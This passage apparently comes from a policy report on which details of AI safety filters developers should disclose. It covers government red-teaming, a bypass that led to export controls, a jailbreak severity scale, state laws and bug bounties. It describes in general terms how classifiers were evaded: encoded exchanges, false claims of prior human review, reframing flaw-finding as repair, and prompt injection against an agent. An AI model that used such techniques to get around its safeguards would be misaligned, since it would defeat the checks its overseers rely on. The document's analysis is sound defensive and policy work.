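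Some safeguards can be hidden without weakening anyone's answers. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without learning where it is. Delayed review of suspicious accounts works like the camera because it leaves replies unchanged, so an attacker can't detect it by comparing them. Users still have reason to want to know that the review exists, since it affects their privacy and they may lose their account because of it. Fable's invisible safeguard was closer to the pit, because it changed the answer and careful testing could reveal it.

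## Which details to publish, and to whom

Disclosing a filter's weights carries different risks from disclosing its list of forbidden topics, and different people need to see them. The developer can also show a detail to a few trusted testers without publishing it.

### Four questions about each detail

No agreed standard tells developers which details of a safeguard to publish. The procedure below is a proposal based on the attacks and tests described earlier, not an industry rule. For each detail, the developer asks four questions:

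- Could an attacker learn it cheaply anyway?
- Would the defense fail if attackers knew it?
- Could the developer change it quickly after a leak?
- Who needs it to check the developer's claims?

The developer should publish any detail that attackers can learn with little effort, because hiding it mostly inconveniences honest people. The developer should also publish a detail that is hard to learn but of little use to attackers, if anyone outside the company needs it.

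The hard cases are details that attackers can't easily learn but could use to do damage. A developer can keep a key secret because it can replace the key in moments. If it can't replace a detail quickly, it should let trusted outsiders assess how much damage a leak would do, while it works on a defense that depends less on the secret.

| Detail | Cheap to learn anyway? | Defense fails if known? | Quick to change? | Who needs it? | Level |
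|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Usually, from its refusals | It shouldn't | No | Everyone who uses the product | Public |
| Blocked categories | Yes, by asking | No, though borderline tasks become easier to find | Partly; new rules may need retraining | Users and researchers in those fields | Public |
| Architecture | Partly | It shouldn't | No | Researchers and testers | Public in outline, the rest to vetted testers |
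| Test results | No | No, if the attack prompts are left out | Not applicable | Anyone relying on the safeguard | Public |
| Thresholds | Only if the attacker can calculate the score | Partly | Yes, but the error rates change too | Testers and auditors | Vetted testers and auditors |
| Weights of a private filter | No | Often | No, it takes retraining | Testers simulating a leak | Vetted testers, under tight control |
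| Keys | Not if they are random | Yes, by design | Yes | Nobody outside | Internal |
| Unfixed bypasses | It varies | Yes | Only once there is a fix | Whoever can fix or assess them | Vetted testers and affected companies, then public |

Publishing test results is safer than publishing thresholds and more useful to most people. A user needs to know that a filter wrongly blocks one request in 2,000, not that its threshold is 0.62. The developer should report the false positive rate and the attack success rate measured at the same setting, and say what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had. Without that information, readers can't tell a static test from a serious adaptive one.

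Keeping weights private is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure after disclosure but doesn't require its owner to disclose it. The developer still needs to know what would happen after a leak. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design because they want to measure the strength of the defense itself. A developer can apply the same standard by giving a few testers the weights and asking them to break the filter.

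A developer that is unsure how widely to share a detail should start with the smaller audience, since it can't take back what it has published.

### The published categories for Fable 5

Anthropic's practice matches the table best on blocked categories. Its list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers names the four categories described earlier and gives the reasons for each. Anthropic prohibits writing ransomware because it helps attackers far more than defenders. It classifies taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, even though the subject sounds dangerous.

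The list also names topics that these classifiers don't cover, such as fraud, cheating in games and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Anthropic notes that separate classifiers block some of these. So a researcher who gets Fable to help with one of these topics hasn't necessarily found a flaw in the cybersecurity filter.

Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws in code that other companies' widely available models can't find, and to allow many requests to find flaws that those models can. As those models improve, some blocked tasks should become allowed, so the published list needs regular updates. Outsiders can check part of this boundary by giving the same code to several models.

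However, the list describes what Anthropic intends, not how often the classifiers achieve it. Anthropic says it blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk requests as a safety margin but gives no percentage, so a security team can't tell whether Fable will refuse a tenth of its routine work or half of it. Publishing a block rate for each category would answer that question and give attackers little help, since they can already see when the system blocks their own requests.

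Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and does not consider it a security problem when someone gets Claude to reveal them. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted what was allegedly the model's internal system prompt, including instructions about refusals and fallback. Attackers learn nothing new from a leak of instructions that the developer has already published.

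### What government testers learned in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI, some of the details that the table reserves for vetted testers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describe what each company shared. The OpenAI column below covers AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse.

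| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes |
| Less protected models | A range from no protection to full protection | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Content rules | Specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria | Internal policy on biological misuse |
| View inside the filter | Classifier scores as the test ran | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |
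| Other help | Architecture details and known vulnerabilities | The option to switch off some safeguards and account bans |

With a range of models, testers could develop an attack on an unprotected one, then adapt it as they added safeguards. They could also compare a jailbreak's output with a full answer from an unprotected model to judge how much the jailbreak had obtained.

With this access, the testers found several universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's system. One encoded the harmful exchange so that the classifiers didn't detect it, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that technique. False statements in a prompt, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content, could also mislead the classifiers. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

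AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, but others exposed mistakes in the surrounding product. In certain configurations, harmful inputs and outputs could bypass moderation entirely. Even a tester who knew everything about the classifier would not have found that problem by testing the classifier alone.

CAISI found a similar problem in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers discovered two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. When they combined the flaws with a prompt injection, they got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

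These findings don't show how much the inside information helped, because neither company reports a comparable team working without it. The testers were also unusually skilled. OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't see the monitor's reasoning and would face account bans, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack on OpenAI's full system took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, which in normal use would probably have led to a ban.

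This result is useful because it separates the effects of two defenses. Informed experts could still beat the filters, but ordinary account monitoring would have made the search difficult to finish. If the testers had faced both defenses and known little about either, the test could not have shown which one stopped them.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. Neither source gives figures that would let outsiders compare the safeguards before and after this work.

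This access was voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. The decision shows that a developer can choose, for each release, who checks its claims. It doesn't show that AISI lost access to the filters on the public version, because Mythos is the version with fewer safeguards, for selected organizations. In June Anthropic had promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers.

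### A bypass that took a model offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported but few people have been able to examine. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

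According to CyberScoop, the administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could the country's adversaries. This resembles Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy will learn how a system works, and it is a sensible way to estimate who could use the technique. It doesn't show how dangerous the technique is, because that depends on what an attacker gains from it.

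Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first program to reward people for reporting security flaws, gave the most detailed outside account. Anthropic had shared the research paper with her privately. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. The bypass exploited the assumption that a filter can separate finding a flaw from fixing one, when a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

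Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing software. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed an open letter, so their support is evidence of how much they valued the models rather than of what the bypass could do.

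Anthropic says that in one case Fable produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw, whereas Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches. Both may be describing the same output, because the natural way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. Anthropic classifies fixing a known flaw as benign and developing an exploit as high-risk, so such a script could fall into either category.

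The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained its new classifier, and Fable returned on July 1. Mythos had returned slightly earlier for some US organizations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes these organizations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the new classifier's extra false positives partly support this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that the organizations most in need of help would now get a weaker model, and that most would never qualify for Mythos. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior is harder to assess, because Anthropic blocked the technique but doesn't say how much useful work the classifier also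 blocks. A before-and-after false positive rate on ordinary repair requests would help settle the disagreement.

She also compared the controls with a 2013 international agreement to restrict trade in "intrusion software". Its wording was so broad that it covered information defenders share during an attack, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of broad rules, but it doesn't show that a narrower filter on a single model would do similar damage.

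According to the table, the paper should have stayed with Anthropic, the government and a few trusted readers until a fix was ready, but Moussouris described the technique publicly within days. This did little harm because Fable was offline, and it gave the public its first independent description of what the government had reacted to. Anthropic or the government could have made the debate better informed from the start, without revealing the technique, by publishing what kind of task the bypass unlocked and whether other models could already do it.

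### Scoring a bypass, and giving credit for secrecy

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks came out of this dispute. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to develop it. The early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The table shows how the draft scores its four measures.

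| Measure | What raises the score | What gives a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | Working on many targets or kinds of attack | Working on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill needed to turn it into an attack | No condition given |
| Discoverability | Being public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeping it confidential |

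Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the technique has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the technique is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

The Amazon technique took two models offline, but by Anthropic's account it would probably be rated only CJS-0, or informational, because weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. That rating depends on the first score, which is based on Anthropic's own testing. An assessor who thought Fable made the work significantly faster would go on to the other three measures.

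Discoverability is the only measure on which secrecy lowers a technique's score. Suppose a technique scores 3 on each of the other three measures, and discoverability has a maximum of 4, as capability gain does. The total is 9 while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and 13 after it becomes public, although the model and the technique have not changed.

Keeping a jailbreak confidential is useful because criminals can't copy a technique they haven't heard of. It may also give developers time to retrain a classifier carefully and avoid a burst of false positives, whereas a public jailbreak needs an immediate response. In Swire's model, too, secrecy helps most against a first attack.

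Keeping a technique confidential doesn't stop someone else from finding it. For discoverability, the draft gives full marks to a technique that is very easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps secret, so a simple technique in a confidential report qualifies for both scores. The Amazon bypass was such a case before Moussouris wrote about it. Anthropic's June 30 outline based discoverability only on whether a technique needed specialist knowledge or was already widely known, and the later draft added confidentiality.

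The rule could also give developers the wrong incentive, because a company could lower its score by persuading a reporter to stay silent, without fixing anything. Assessors could avoid this by giving two ratings, one that assumes everyone knows the technique and one for the present situation. The first would show how badly the safeguard had failed, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and the second would help set the deadline for a fix.

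### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

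This is close to the division in the table. A developer could probably justify withholding a threshold or a known bypass, but normally has to say that it has withheld something. The law doesn't require developers to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, so a framework can comply and still leave a filter's error rates unknown.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, regulators get more detail than the public. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports with very few redactions. They also publish summaries of these documents where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, but may remove details that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

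New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. California allows 15 days to report. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm probably doesn't count as a critical incident under California's definition, so these deadlines may not apply to most bypasses that researchers find.

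In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors could verify details that outsiders need checked but a developer can't safely publish. The value of these audits will depend on what auditors can access. An auditor who reads only a company's test summary can check whether the company followed its own procedures. Finding out whether the safeguard works requires access to the filter, its scores and unprotected versions of the model.

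OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI, because no state can fully match federal expertise, resources and access. The 2025 tests support the claim about expertise. But a single federal tester would leave fewer independent people looking for mistakes, so state-required audits could still be useful.

### Reporting a bypass from outside

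People without government access also find bypasses, and they need somewhere to report them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

When a technique works on several companies' models, a neutral coordinator can contact all of them. One example is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University's long-established center for handling software flaws. The notice describes in general terms two techniques, each reported by a different outside researcher. According to the center, various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to block the techniques.

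A notice like this shows that vendors responded, but not that their fixes lasted. In December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported a security researcher's complaint about Inception, one of the two techniques in the notice. He said that Anthropic had marked his report as resolved, that Claude was later vulnerable to the same prompts, and that the company didn't answer his messages about this. The CERT notice confirms that the technique was real and that vendors knew of it by April 2025. The claims about the failed fix and the unanswered messages rest on the researcher's account.

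*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* is a reporter's own account of a separate case. In it, the reporter complains of 94 days of "non-response" from Anthropic and notes that both of their HackerOne reports were dismissed. The reporter published evidence of the correspondence but reserved the technical findings for regulators, Anthropic and other authorized reviewers. Withholding the findings is a responsible way to handle an unfixed flaw, but it prevents readers from judging whether Anthropic missed a real problem or correctly rejected a mistaken report.

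Two complaints can't show how often Anthropic neglects reports, and people whose reports it handled well have less reason to write about them. Developers could provide better evidence, without helping attackers, by publishing how many reports they receive, how many they accept, and how long they take to reply and to fix a problem.

They should also explain what "resolved" means. A fix to a learned filter can stop working when the developer retrains the filter or changes the model behind it, so the developer should keep a private collection of every accepted bypass and test each new version against it. This static test gives little evidence about new attacks, but it would catch an old prompt that had started working again. The person who reported the bypass could also rerun it if the developer told them when the fix was in place.

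Software researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This gives the vendor a reason to act, but a single period doesn't suit every bypass. OpenAI fixed the ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks to retrain a classifier while its most capable public model was offline. If a developer misses the deadline for fixing a dangerous universal jailbreak, the researcher can publish when they reported it, what kind of task it unlocks and that it hasn't been fixed, and give the working prompt only to a coordinator or government tester.
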